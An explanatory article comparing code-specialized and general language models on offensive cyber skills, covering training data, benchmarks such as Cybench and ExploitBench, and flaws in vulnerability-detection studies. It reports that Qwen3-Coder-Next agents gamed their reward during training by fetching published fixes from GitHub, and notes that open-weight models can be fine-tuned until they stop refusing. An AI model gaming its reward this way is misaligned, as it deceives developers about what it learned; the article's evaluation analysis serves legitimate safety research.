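# Offensive cyber capability of code-specialized language models

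## Code-specialized models and the attack skills in question

A code-specialized language model is one trained mainly on source code or software-engineering tasks. General models are trained on a much broader range of text that includes code. Well-known code-specialized models include Code Llama from Meta, StarCoder from the open research community BigCode, Codestral from the French company Mistral AI, and the Qwen-Coder series from Alibaba. Programmers use these models to complete half-written lines, explain unfamiliar code, fix bugs and, more recently, carry out whole programming jobs with little supervision. Many are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), run the model on their own hardware and modify it.

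Attackers also work with code, so training on code might make a model better at breaking software than a general model of similar size and age. When a company sells a model for programming, buyers, regulators and safety testers may expect only programming risks from it, such as buggy output. If the training also improves attack skills, that expectation is wrong, and pre-release tests and legal compute thresholds designed for general models may miss these models.

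### How developers make a code model

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a fragment about as long as a short word) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. Developers of code models usually add a variant called fill-in-the-middle, in which the model predicts a missing passage from the code before and after it. Code models differ mainly in whether this training starts from scratch or from an existing model, and in the data used.

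The most direct approach is to train on code from the start. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of 15.5 billion parameters that BigCode trained on 1 trillion tokens covering more than 80 programming languages, all from permissively licensed projects on GitHub, the main website where programmers publish code. BigCode then trained this base model on another 35 billion tokens of Python to produce StarCoder. The base model's training data still included a fair amount of English. Markdown files, mostly documentation, made up about 10% of it, discussions of bugs and feature requests about 7%, and commits (records of single changes, each with a short explanation) about 4%. BigCode took the same approach with its next models, of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that their training set contained more than 900 billion tokens.

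Most later developers began with a finished general model and trained it further on code, a step known as continued pretraining. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) built Code Llama this way, training Llama 2, Meta's general model at the time, on 500 billion more tokens, or 1 trillion for the largest version. The samples were 85% code, 8% text about code and 7% ordinary text. The researchers also trained the same architecture on code alone and found that starting from Llama 2 gave better results for the same budget.

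Alibaba did the same on a larger scale. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes six models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, that started from the general Qwen2.5 models and were trained on about 5.5 trillion more tokens. Single files made up 5.2 trillion of these tokens, and long stretches of whole repositories, from which a model can learn how a project's files depend on one another, made up roughly 300 billion. The mixture was 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, which kept these code-specialized models broadly capable. In a trial on the 7-billion-parameter model, training on code alone gave slightly better results on common coding tests than the mixture did (49.8 against 48.3), but much worse results when the average included mathematics and general knowledge (31.3 against 55.0).

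The newest approach trains models as agents, which work in a loop, running a command and reading the result before the next step. An agent told to fix a failing test runs the test, reads the error message, opens the file at fault, edits it and runs the test again. Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, released in July 2025, first went through ordinary training on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*. The company then ran agent training in 20,000 environments in parallel, according to its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Qwen3-Coder*.

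*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of how such tasks are made. Alibaba's team collected real bug fixes from GitHub, rebuilt each project as it was before the fix in an isolated container, and kept a test that could tell the broken version from the repaired one. They also planted new bugs in working code. This produced about 800,000 tasks that a computer can grade automatically. The model began as the general Qwen3-Next and went through continued pretraining on trillions of tokens before agent training. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar curriculum in four stages, with agentic reinforcement learning last. During reinforcement learning for Qwen3-Coder-Next, the average attempt grew from 50 steps to 130. The reward depended mostly on the final result, and late in training the agents began to fetch the published fix from GitHub, until the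 team blocked them from doing so.

Developers now apply agent training to general models as well as code models, so the word "Coder" in a model's name has become a weak guide to how much software training the model received. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that its method raised Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model, from about 32% to 42% on a benchmark of real bug fixes in several programming languages, and that Alibaba used the same method on its general flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), about 6,000 examples were enough to raise the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems.

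### A coding model is not a coding tool

Public debate often confuses code-specialized models with general models that run inside a coding product. Claude Code is the usual example, but the Claude models it runs are general ones. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the product as a layer around these models that supplies tools and manages the text they receive. Such a layer is called a harness. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* makes the same distinction between the raw model and the software that handles its tools, prompts and memory.

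The same coding harness can run a general model or a code-specialized one. Willison notes that Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3-Coder, for example, included instructions for running the model inside Claude Code. A report that a criminal used "an AI coding tool" is therefore not evidence about specialization unless it also names the model.

The harness affects results a good deal. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 36.2% in one harness and 25.8% in Qwen Code, Alibaba's own. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from late 2025, scored between 51.7% and 58.4% across the same harnesses. So a strong general model can beat a code-specialized one even at coding, although the two are unlikely to be close in size. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

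### Three attack skills

*Vulnerability discovery* means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The most common test asks a model whether a piece of code is vulnerable, yes or no. Sultana, Afreen and Eisty (2026), for example, did this with C and C++ code in *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis*. Most of the research follows this pattern. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025), a review of the field, counted 91 papers on C and C++ and only four on Java, and found just one that worked at the level of a whole file. These tests measure whether a model recognizes a flaw in a snippet that someone else has selected, but a person looking for flaws in a real program must first work out where to look. More demanding tests give the model a complete project and ask for a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw is real, often by crashing the program.

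*Exploit writing* is the step after discovering a vulnerability. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain, for example, control of the program or access to data it should protect. Testers can check this skill objectively by running the exploit against a copy of the vulnerable software and seeing whether it works.

Many such tests take the form of capture the flag (CTF), a type of security contest in which solving a challenge reveals a hidden string, the flag. A simple challenge might consist of a small website with a faulty login check. The contestant gets the site's source code, spots the fault, gets past the login on a live copy and reads the flag on the page behind it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions into a test for agents. At each step the agent issues a command, the system executes it, and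 the output goes into the agent's memory. The score is 1 if the agent finds the flag and 0 otherwise. Because the challenges come from real contests, their difficulty can be measured by the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. A CTF score mixes several skills, though, because the challenges include cryptography and forensics, and most require the contestant to find the flaw as well as exploit it.

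*Malware generation* means producing software meant to do harm, for example by spying on a computer's owner or locking files for ransom. Malware doesn't need a vulnerability if an attacker can trick the victim into running it. Tests usually give a model a list of malicious requests and count how many it answers. Some also check whether the resulting code runs and does what the request asked for.

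The count of answered requests measures a model's willingness, while the check on the code measures its ability. A refusal shows only that the model was unwilling, not what it could have produced. Answering requests isn't evidence of ability either, since a model can answer every one with broken code.

A model's willingness to help also depends on which version the tester picked. Rozière and colleagues released Code Llama both as a base model, which continues the text it receives, and as an Instruct version, fine-tuned on about 5 billion further tokens to follow instructions. Meta added safety examples only during the fine-tuning. Because the weights are open, a user can choose the base model or fine-tune the Instruct version again until it stops refusing. For open-weight models, ability is therefore the better measure of what a determined attacker could get out of them. Refusals matter more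 for casual misuse and for models available only through a company's own service.

### Two ways of keeping score

Tests in which a model produces something that either works or fails usually report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its first Codex model, introduced the standard way to estimate it. The tester makes n attempts at a task, counts the c that succeed, and works out how likely a random draw of k attempts is to contain a success:

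pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a. If 2 attempts out of 10 succeed, pass@1 is 0.2, while pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Allowing more attempts per problem (a higher k) can widen or narrow the gap between two models' scores. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the smallest Llama 2 scored 12.2% at one attempt and the smallest Code Llama 33.5%. At 100 attempts they scored 44.4% and 85.9%, so the gap almost doubled. Between the largest versions, the gap shrank from 22.5 points at one attempt to about 9 at 100. The score at 100 attempts matters more when an attacker can test exploits on a private copy of the target, and the score at one attempt matters more when the attacker has a single chance at a live system.

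Yes-or-no tests of vulnerability detection more often report *F1*. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable items that the model flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 50 of 100 functions are vulnerable. A careful model flags 30 functions, 24 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.60. A useless model that flags all 100 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is higher, at 0.67.

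*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* includes a test on pairs of nearly identical functions, one vulnerable and one safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best F1 of the five models, 0.66, but it flagged almost every function, catching 92% of the vulnerable ones with a precision of 51%. Qwen3-Coder-Next had an F1 of 0.51 and classified both functions correctly in fewer than 1% of pairs. That last figure counts correct answers, so higher is better, though Alibaba's team treats lower as better and presents the result as a strength. On balanced test sets, then, an F1 between 0.5 and 0.67 may reflect no skill.

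### Comparing a model with its sibling

To find out what specialization adds, researchers need to compare a code-specialized model with a general model of about the same size from the same developer, generation and base. Llama 2 and Code Llama at 7 billion parameters form such a pair, as do Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. If the code model does better on the same tasks under the same conditions, the extra training on code is the most likely reason. StarCoder was not built from a general model, so researchers can only compare it with unrelated models of similar size.

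Well-matched pairs of code-specialized and general models are rarer than the literature suggests. Sultana and her co-authors compared five pairs, and three are poorly matched. Codestral has 22 billion parameters while its partner, Mistral, has 7 billion, which favours the code model. Code Llama, from August 2023, is paired with Llama 3.1, a newer-generation model released almost a year later, which favours the general model. DeepSeek-Coder is paired with a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, so the two have different base models. Averaging over the five pairs does not make these errors cancel predictably.

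Even in a well-matched pair, the general model has usually been trained on plenty of code as well. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) notes that the training data of the general Qwen2.5 included coding data from Qwen2.5-Coder. Comparing the two therefore measures the effect of additional code, and probably understates the overall effect of code training. A comparison can also overstate that effect, because the code model has had more training in total. Code Llama received 500 billion tokens that Llama 2 never got, and some of its advantage might come from more training of any kind. Ruling that out would require a third model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

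The remaining confounds come from how the tester runs the comparison. If one sibling refuses more often, its score drops for reasons unrelated to skill, so the tester needs to count refusals separately. Both models need the same number of attempts and the same harness. Preferably, the tester uses more than one harness, because a model may have trained on the command format of one and perform worse with another's. Qwen3-Coder-Next's ten-point spread on Terminal-Bench across harnesses is as large as many of the differences that researchers attribute to the models themselves.

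Alibaba's tests of Qwen3-Coder-Next include a useful comparison with its general-purpose sibling, Qwen3-Next, but not on security. The code model scored higher on competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 2100 against 1875, and on one mathematics contest (83% against 70%). It scored slightly lower on simple function-writing and about the same on general knowledge. For security, Alibaba instead compared it with models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Those tests covered threat analysis, vulnerability detection and secure coding. Alibaba mentions exploitation and capture the flag only in its plans for future models.

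## Why learning to code might or might not teach attack

A code-specialized model could plausibly be better at attack than its general-purpose counterpart, equally good or worse. The result depends on how much of an attacker's work is programming, and on what a model learns from code besides how to write it.

### What attack shares with programming

Someone looking for a security flaw reads other people's code, works out what it does with its input, writes short scripts to test a suspicion, and runs the program under a debugger to see where it fails. A programmer fixing a bug does much the same. Both spend a lot of time in a shell, the text interface for giving a computer commands.

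Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how closely finding vulnerabilities resembles ordinary coding work. Mythos Preview is a general model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how the testers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started the model inside Claude Code and asked it to look for a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check, adding logging or using a debugger when needed. It finished with either a bug report or the conclusion that it had found nothing. An agent repairing a failing test follows the same loop with a different goal, and Claude Code is also a harness for that kind of work.

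Training on code also exposes a model to security material. Programmers publish security fixes as commits, which show the faulty lines next to the corrected ones, often with a note on what was wrong. Attackers already learn from these fixes. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a patch helps attackers find the bug, which they can then exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. GitHub also hosts exploits that researchers published to demonstrate flaws, and solutions to capture-the-flag challenges.

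Much of this material appears in the sources that code corpora draw on. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, ranks BigCode's dataset The Stack as the most influential resource for pretraining code models. The second version of The Stack combines source files with notebooks, bug discussions and pull requests (proposed changes, usually with reviewers' comments). General models are also trained on some of this data, but less than models trained mostly on code. It is unclear how much of the data concerns security.

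Agent training could add persistence. An agent that stops at the first error message gets no reward, so reinforcement learning favours agents that read the error and try something else. Writing an exploit also takes many tries. ExploitBench, which tests models on known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, allows 300 turns per attempt (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). Qwen3-Coder-Next's agents also learned to download the published fix when they could. This resembles hacking, much of which involves looking for routes that the designer did not intend.

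If attack is mostly programming with a different goal, a code-specialized model should have an advantage before anyone trains it on security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme that gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, states that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix vulnerabilities in it. It is more doubtful whether the same ability extends to exploiting them.

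### Where the resemblance breaks down

Pretraining rewards a model equally for predicting safe and unsafe lines of code. Programmers who write a vulnerable function usually don't know that it is vulnerable, so nothing in the file marks it. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examines this problem in BigCode's second dataset, which contains hidden vulnerabilities alongside sound code. A model trained on such files might reproduce a common mistake without learning that it is a mistake. Commits and bug discussions label some flaws, but commits made up little of StarCoder's training data, and most commits have nothing to do with security.

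Agent training has a different gap. An agent trained to pass a test suite learns to make software work in the cases that programmers thought of, while an attacker looks for one they missed. Carlini and colleagues give an example from FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Its code was safe only if no frame was divided into more than about 65,000 pieces. Real videos use a handful, so a programmer could fix bugs in the library for a long time without considering what happens above that limit. The vulnerability went unnoticed for 16 years despite heavy testing.

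Mythos Preview did look for such cases, so a model can learn to do this, but the example doesn't show that it learned to from training on bug fixes. Open models trained to repair software have done poorly on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities.

An account in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) suggests that a strong coding model may be able to carry out the steps of security research but still need an expert to choose them. Andrew MacPherson, a security engineer, was using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other coding agents to study a serious flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. MacPherson first asked the model to analyse the patch directly, many times and in different ways, without success. MacPherson then guided it through a security researcher's routine of setting up a test environment, considering where an attacker could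 get in, and fuzzing the program, which means feeding it large amounts of malformed or unusual input. Within a week this led to previously unknown vulnerabilities. Fuzzing takes expertise even with conventional tools, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes. People must configure the tools, run them and interpret the results.

A model may also be able to find a flaw but not exploit it. In ExploitBench, every model that Cheng and colleagues discuss could trigger the flaws it was given, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards exploiting them. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code in the engine. In the same harness, no other model did this with any of them.

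Claude Opus 4.6 was already a strong programmer, but Anthropic had described it as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In an earlier test on the Firefox browser, it produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. Exploitation may need something that programming doesn't supply. Another possible explanation is that an exploit has many steps, all of which must work, so steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in completed exploits. A model that succeeds at each of 20 steps 80% of the time completes all of them about 1% of the time, while one that succeeds 97% of the time per step completes them more than half the time. This second explanation is compatible with coding skill carrying over to exploitation, but if it is right, a small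 advantage in coding won't show up in exploit tests until a model is already quite good.

Many attacks involve little source code. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, outside testers tried the model on simulated company networks that contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. An attacker moving through such a network needs to know how administrators set up machines and where they take shortcuts. Mythos Preview completed one simulation that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on another that imitated an industrial control environment. Tricking an employee into opening a file takes knowledge of people, which is even further from programming.

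Training mainly on code may weaken this broader knowledge, as Alibaba's trial of training on code alone suggested, though mixing in other data, as in the released Qwen2.5-Coder models, limits the loss. Tools can make up for some missing knowledge. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that models with no fine-tuning for cybersecurity could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines when researchers gave them a purpose-built toolkit. A code-specialized model that is good at using tools might therefore be better at attacking networks than its training data would suggest.

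### What malware filters remove

One of the main reasons to expect coding skill to transfer to attack is that training data contains security material, and the filters BigCode describes are far too narrow to remove all of it. *The Stack* (2022), the paper on the first version of BigCode's dataset, lists the removal of malicious code as future work. Before releasing version 1.2, on which it trained StarCoder, BigCode removed 654 files that a detection tool on the hosting site Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe.

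Li and colleagues warn that malicious code may remain in the dataset and that StarCoder might be able to generate malware. They give this as the reason the model's licence forbids using it to create or spread malware, but the licence does not change what the model can do.

For StarCoder 2, BigCode scanned source code, pull requests, notebooks and bug discussions with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. It added unofficial malware signatures (patterns that identify known malicious files) but left out those with a high risk of false alarms. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* reports that the scan removed 59,442 files out of 654 million, or about one in 11,000. BigCode gives no reason in its description of the scan, but the worry about generated malware probably still applied, and scanning also protects people who download the dataset.

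An antivirus scan of this kind can remove copies of known malware, but it will usually miss a newly written exploit, and it isn't designed to remove security fixes or explanations of how attacks work. Filtering may therefore make a model somewhat worse at reproducing existing malware while leaving in the data most of what it could learn about finding and exploiting flaws. Developers still use the filtered data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a subset of StarCoder's data, a collection that excludes malicious code but includes 54 GB of bug discussions and other issues and 32 GB of commits.

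### Where developers think the skill came from

In 2021, OpenAI judged that its first Codex model did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware. In 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. They called its hacking abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy," and added that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

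Anthropic credits three general gains and lists coding first, but its evidence is a comparison between successive general models that differ in many ways at once. Code specialization mainly improves coding. Continued pretraining on code, as in Code Llama, might do little for autonomy, while agent training like Qwen3-Coder's might improve all three. Anthropic's account is therefore better evidence for transfer from agent training than from code data alone.

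Anthropic's earlier statements complicate the claim that attack skill simply emerged. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its models' earlier success at finding and exploiting flaws in contests as a by-product of building useful assistants. It then explains that the company deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated systems for weaknesses. The researchers avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 solved more of the Cybench contest challenges with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, did with ten. Defensive training may well have contributed to that result, although the two models also differ in other ways. If Mythos Preview received similar training, part of its attack skill could come from that training without anyone having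 trained it to attack.

Anthropic is more cautious about Claude Opus 5, a later general model, saying that it did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and that any cyber skill the model has "likely" reflects general gains. Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but remained well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. General improvement evidently does not raise the two skills at the same rate.

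Developers have also tried to separate coding skill from attack skill. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, and that it had experimented with selectively reducing the model's cyber capabilities during training. If that worked, coding skill can improve without attack skill improving too. The release announcement is weak evidence that it did, because it compares the model's cyber capabilities only with those of Mythos Preview, which was more capable in every area.

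In December 2025, OpenAI said that general improvements in its models had also produced jumps in cybersecurity capability. It reported three such jumps on one of its main security tests, with the code-specialized models GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. These are jumps over time, though, and OpenAI's later figures put GPT-5.2-Codex level with its general-purpose counterpart on security contests. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented that model as the first the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, so its results cannot show what coding alone contributes.

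The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was more tentative after evaluating GPT-5.5, a general model from OpenAI. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute said that if attack skill is emerging as a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* instead presents the by-product explanation as the institute's finding. The conditional version fits the evidence better, because testing a finished model can measure its skill but can't show which part of its training produced that skill.

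### What to expect from a fair comparison

If Anthropic's account is right, attack skill does not depend entirely on direct attack training, at least in the largest general models. It could still depend almost entirely on such training in the much smaller open-weight models that make up most of the sibling pairs.

A tie between a code model and its general sibling would be harder to interpret. The general model may already have seen enough code that more adds little, or the code model may have gained programming skill but lost broader knowledge. In the second case, the code model should do better on tasks with source code and worse on tasks that involve networks or people, and these differences would cancel out in a single average score.

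| View | Code-specialized model against its sibling | Effect of direct attack training |
|---|---|---|
| Coding skill carries over to attack | Ahead, most clearly when the task includes source code | Adds to an existing lead |
| Extra code adds little, or its benefits and costs cancel out | About level on average | Helps both models by similar amounts |
| Attack skill needs its own training | About level, with both weak | Accounts for nearly all of the gain |

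## Finding vulnerable code: coder models against general models

Most direct comparisons of code-specialized and general models on security use the yes-or-no test of vulnerability discovery. Sultana and colleagues compared five pairs of models in January 2026 and concluded that code-specific pretraining offered no clear advantage. This conclusion fairly describes their scores, but the scores are too unreliable to rule out an advantage.

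### Five pairs of models on Big-Vul

The study set four tasks. For detection, the model read a C or C++ function and answered yes or no to whether it was vulnerable. Two other tasks were to rate a vulnerability's severity and how hard it would be to exploit, both as low, medium or high. The fourth was to write a repair. All tasks except repair used Big-Vul, a dataset from 348 open-source projects that labels 11,823 functions as vulnerable and 253,096 as safe. The researchers discarded most of the safe functions to make the two classes equal in size.

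They tested each model in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model received a question and the function. In the few-shot setting, it also received two worked examples. Both settings used instruction-following versions of the models. For the third setting, they fine-tuned the base versions on at most 8,000 examples. The table gives the F1 scores for detection, with the general model first in each pair.

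| General model / code model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B / Code Llama 7B | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Gemma 7B / CodeGemma 7B | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B / Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.67 / 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B / Codestral 22B | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled Llama) 8B / DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.72 |

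The code model leads in six of the 15 comparisons. But the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek pairs are poorly matched, and only the Gemma and Qwen pairs are closely matched. Google released Gemma and CodeGemma two months apart in 2024, and Alibaba released both Qwen models in September of that year.

CodeGemma outperforms Gemma at finding vulnerable code in all three settings. Qwen2.5-Coder outperforms Qwen2.5 only after fine-tuning, by 0.74 to 0.67, and scores far lower in the zero-shot setting. Across the three classification tasks (detecting vulnerabilities, rating severity and rating difficulty), the two code models lead in five of six comparisons after fine-tuning, though never by more than 0.07. With prompting alone, they lead in about half of the comparisons.

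CodeGemma's few-shot lead over Gemma is doubtful because the study reports it inconsistently. CodeGemma's F1 score is 0.04 higher than Gemma's in the table but 0.09 lower in a separate list of differences. The study also gives the two models' average as 0.57, although their scores in the table average 0.77. If the list and the average are right, Gemma scored about 0.62 and CodeGemma about 0.53.

Formatting may explain some of the other gaps. Prompted models sometimes gave no usable answer, and Gemma followed the required format less well than Qwen or Mistral. CodeGemma's zero-shot lead may therefore partly reflect better formatting. Instruction-following models are also trained with a particular template that marks who is speaking. The researchers ran Code Llama with the template for Llama 3.1, which was released 11 months after Code Llama, so Code Llama can't have learned it in training.

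### What a detector with no skill would score

The F1 of a detector that calls every function vulnerable depends only on p, the share of test functions that are vulnerable:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A rule that labels every function vulnerable would have an F1 score of 0.67 on a balanced test set, but only 0.09 on the whole of Big-Vul, where about 4.5% of functions are labeled vulnerable. Whether an F1 of 0.6 is poor or impressive therefore depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set.

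Sultana and colleagues balanced the data for detection but did not describe the test portion separately. They probably split the data after balancing it, which would make the test portion roughly balanced too. If so, 16 of the 20 prompted scores are lower than a model would get by always answering "vulnerable". Two of the four exceptions are the inconsistent few-shot scores for Gemma and CodeGemma.

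The zero-shot gap between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder could come entirely from how often each model flags functions as vulnerable. On balanced data, a detector that flags functions at random would match Qwen2.5's score of 0.58 if it flagged 69% of them, and Qwen2.5-Coder's 0.32 if it flagged 24%. Random flagging can't be expected to score above 0.67. After fine-tuning, the general Qwen2.5 was at that level, but every other model exceeded it and so had learned something about the labels.

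It is also unclear which kind of F1 the study used for detection. It mentions weighted F1, an average of the scores for each class, only for the two rating tasks. If the detection scores are weighted too, always answering "vulnerable" would score 0.33 and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. More of the prompted scores would then beat a trivial rule, but Qwen2.5-Coder's 0.32 and 0.30 would still match the result of giving nearly every function the same answer.

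Besides the code, the prompts also included the type of vulnerability, a description of it and its number in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. This information revealed the answer if only vulnerable functions came with it, and encouraged false alarms if safe functions came with the description of a flaw fixed elsewhere in the same commit. Either way, the test did not measure how well a model finds flaws from code alone.

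### Wrong labels and copied functions

The fine-tuned scores have a different problem, unreliable labels, which *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) documented. Big-Vul's creators collected commits that fixed vulnerabilities and labelled the earlier version of every changed function as vulnerable. But programmers who fix a flaw often tidy the spacing or adjust other functions in the same commit, so harmless functions were labelled vulnerable too. A manual check that the paper cites found that only 25% of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels were correct.

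With labels like these, even a perfect detector would score badly. On a balanced set, it would flag only the quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable that really were vulnerable. Its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.25, for an F1 of 0.40, below the 0.67 for always answering "vulnerable". The distilled DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuned score of 0.93 therefore can't come from recognizing real flaws alone. It must largely reflect patterns in how the dataset was labelled, or hints in the commit messages, which the researchers kept in the fine-tuning data.

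Models also score higher when test functions are copies of training functions. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in a widely used Big-Vul test set were exact copies of functions in the training set. Random splitting also lets a model train on a later fix and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

To avoid these problems, the team built a new dataset, PrimeVul, from four existing ones, including Big-Vul. They removed duplicates and put the newest commits in the test portion. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the official vulnerability record pointed to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct.

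Scores were much lower on PrimeVul, the cleaner dataset. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder 2, fine-tuned on Big-Vul, had an F1 of 0.68 on Big-Vul's test set and 0.03 on PrimeVul's. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable, so labeling every function vulnerable would have scored 0.05. Fine-tuning StarCoder 2 on PrimeVul instead raised its PrimeVul score to 0.18, which is still poor.

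*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) points out that balanced tests don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. The paper's collection of recent functions contains 646 vulnerable and 24,890 safe ones. A detector that catches 80% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones would have a precision of 0.80 on a balanced set but only 0.09 on this collection, where about nine in ten alarms would be false.

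A model's accuracy may be higher or lower on one dataset than on another. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), a small DeepSeek-Coder model fine-tuned on the TitanVul dataset was right 79% of the time on outside data but only 58% on TitanVul's own test.

### Scoring well without understanding the flaw

A detector can beat chance even on PrimeVul by measuring how complicated a function is, without analyzing the vulnerability itself. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) reduced each function to 23 simple measurements, such as counts of loops and of pointer operations, and trained conventional classifiers on them. The classifiers reached an F1 of 0.203, compared with 0.207 for the best code model tested and 0.171 for StarCoder 2. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of the classifiers' score. Complicated functions are more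 likely to contain flaws, and a fine-tuned language model may have learned little more than this correlation.

In the same comparison, the general model GPT-4o scored 0.053, barely above random guessing at 0.044. The researchers fine-tuned the code models for the task but only prompted GPT-4o, so fine-tuning alone could explain why the code models scored much higher.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for such shortcuts directly in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* They fine-tuned five models, which scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions but wrongly flagged many functions that had already been patched. Teaching the models to write out their reasoning reduced the false alarms but made them miss more real flaws. Most of the safe functions in Big-Vul must also be unrelated code, because they outnumber the vulnerable ones by more than 20 to 1. The models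 that Sultana and colleagues fine-tuned could have used the same shortcut, so the small leads of CodeGemma and Qwen2.5-Coder may only mean that code models learn such patterns faster.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

A stricter test shows the model a vulnerable function and its patched version separately and gives credit only if it classifies both correctly. The two versions are nearly identical, so counting variables helps very little. Guessing at random on each function would get 25% of pairs right. When Ding and colleagues introduced this test on PrimeVul, StarCoder 2 got 2% right and GPT-4 got 13%, mostly because they gave both versions the same answer.

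Newer models have also done poorly. According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, Qwen3-Coder-Next got fewer than 1% of pairs right and reversed the two answers in nearly 5%. GLM-4.7, a general model from Z.ai, got 21% right and reversed the answers in 13%. The two models come from different developers, so the difference can't be attributed to code training.

Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, compare sibling models more cleanly. They used 586 pairs of functions from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their software, Vul-RAG, first prompts the model to summarize what a function does. It then retrieves notes on past flaws in similar code, and the model checks whether the function contains the cause of those flaws and lacks the fix.

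| Model | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (general) | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B (general) | 25% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 28% |
| Coin toss | 25% |

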